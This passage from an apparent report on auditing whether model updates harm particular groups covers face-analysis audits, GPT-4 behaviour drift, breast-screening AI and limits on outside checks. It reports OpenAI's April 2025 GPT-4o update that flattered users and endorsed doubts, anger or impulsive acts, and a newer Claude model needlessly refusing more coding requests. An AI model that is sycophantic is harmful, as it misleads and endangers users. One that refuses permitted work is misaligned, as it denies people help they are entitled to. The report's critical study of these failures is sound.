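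They conclude that the revision did not make outcomes fairer. The gap between the groups in this measure shrank from 0.0151 to 0.0068, a change they report as not significant (p = 0.44). That p-value is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since the change is three times its reported standard deviation. Neither the average nor the gap shows whether Black children or the others became worse off.

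### Face analysis before and after a public audit

The best-known before-and-after audit concerns services that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In 2017, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project tested three of them on photographs of members of parliament from several countries. All three made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and added two other companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women:

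| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The audit also allows a rough check of whether results got worse for any of four groups defined by sex and skin type. Error rates for lighter-skinned men, who had the least to gain, stayed the same or fell slightly. The only increase was for darker-skinned men at Face++, from 0.7% to 1.3%, or about two more errors among 318 photographs.

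Audit results depend on how the auditor scores missing or uncertain answers. Raji and Buolamwini left out photographs in which a service found no face, so a service could have improved its score after an update by failing to detect difficult faces. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of only 3.5% for darker-skinned women because it excluded answers with less than 99% confidence.

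The companies in the first audit improved within seven months, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it isn't certain that publicity caused the difference. Success on this task didn't carry over to others. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms for matching two photographs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. In 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police.

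### Updates to language models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that had switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would appear to have lost the ability to do the task. Chen and colleagues later tested equal numbers of primes and non-primes and found a smaller fall in accuracy, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Many of the June version's programs failed because it had put formatting marks around the code, which the test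 treated as part of the program.

This objection matters less for a no-harm promise, because the promise concerns the answers users receive. A person could ignore the formatting marks, but software that ran the code directly would break, so the two kinds of user belong in separate groups. The objection is still right that a test limited to one kind of question can't show whether the model got worse overall.

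OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows that a harmful change can pass a company's tests. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when this encouraged doubts, anger or impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began rolling it back three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reports that its new model version did well in standard evaluations and that users in a small live comparison seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to make the model sycophantic, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

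Splitting the live comparison by group might not have helped, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI needed a different loss, such as the rate at which the model endorses a harmful plan, and splitting that loss by group would have mattered. OpenAI mentions risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance, but reports no separate results for users in distress or any other group.

Companies also publish comparisons when they release a model. Anthropic's figures for coding requests show that Claude Sonnet 5 needlessly refused more of them than Sonnet 4.6 did. The figures are broken down by topic, so they can't show whether the extra refusals fell mainly on one group of users, such as people writing in a particular language.

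### How close audits come to certifying groups

Studies of breast screening come closest to the release test, but they compare AI with human readers, not with an earlier version of the same model. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) used 306,839 cases from three UK regions. Screening with AI as one of the two readers passed non-inferiority or superiority tests for every subgroup by age, breast density and ethnicity.

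Other screening studies had too few cancers to reach such a clear result. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), two subgroups failed a test of sensitivity with a five-point margin. For women from the most deprived areas, the AI's sensitivity was 7.0 points higher than the human reader's, but the 95% interval ran from 10.3 points lower to 24.4 points higher. For women of mixed ethnicity, it was 4.8 points lower, with an interval from 16.0 points lower to no difference. Both results are "undecided" and do not prove harm.

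In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. The earlier sample-size formula requires about 340 cancers in a single group for a five-point margin if 10% of them switch between caught and missed. Most of these subgroups would therefore have been too small to test, even with that generous margin and no correction for the number of groups.

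A developer could use the same design to compare an old model with a new one. But these studies define subgroups by a short list of single attributes. Certifying intersections of those attributes, or every group that a simple rule can define, would require far more cancer cases than any of the studies had.

### What outside auditors cannot check

An outsider checking an update needs both models' results on each case, but most publications give only totals. A system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model, typically gives each version's failure rate but not its result on each prompt. Suppose the old model fails on 2% of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 3%. The upper limit on harm is 1.5 points if the new model fails on every prompt that the old one failed on, and 2.2 points if they fail on entirely different prompts. With a margin of two points, the update passes under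 the first limit and is undecided under the second, although the published rates are the same.

Outside auditors need group labels as well as paired results. If they have to infer race or age from other information, they face the same uncertainty as a developer who uses a proxy. They also usually have no labelled sample for measuring the proxy's errors. Privacy rules can prevent outsiders from repeating even an audit that did have labels. For instance, Davis and colleagues can share their code but not the veterans' records.

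Old versions are easiest to access when a model is simple and its formula is public. The two versions of the formula that UTICalc uses before a urine test have seven different yes/no inputs in total, so only 128 kinds of record are possible. Anyone with both formulas can list every kind of child whose recommendation changes, and needs patient data only to find out which recommendation was better.

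Versions of a language model that runs on a company's servers are much harder to compare, because outsiders can't run a version on new prompts once the company withdraws it. They can still compare a new model with saved answers from the old one, much as Raji and Buolamwini compared new face-analysis services with results from 2017. But if someone later suspects harm to a group that the saved prompts barely cover, only the company can run the old model again to check.
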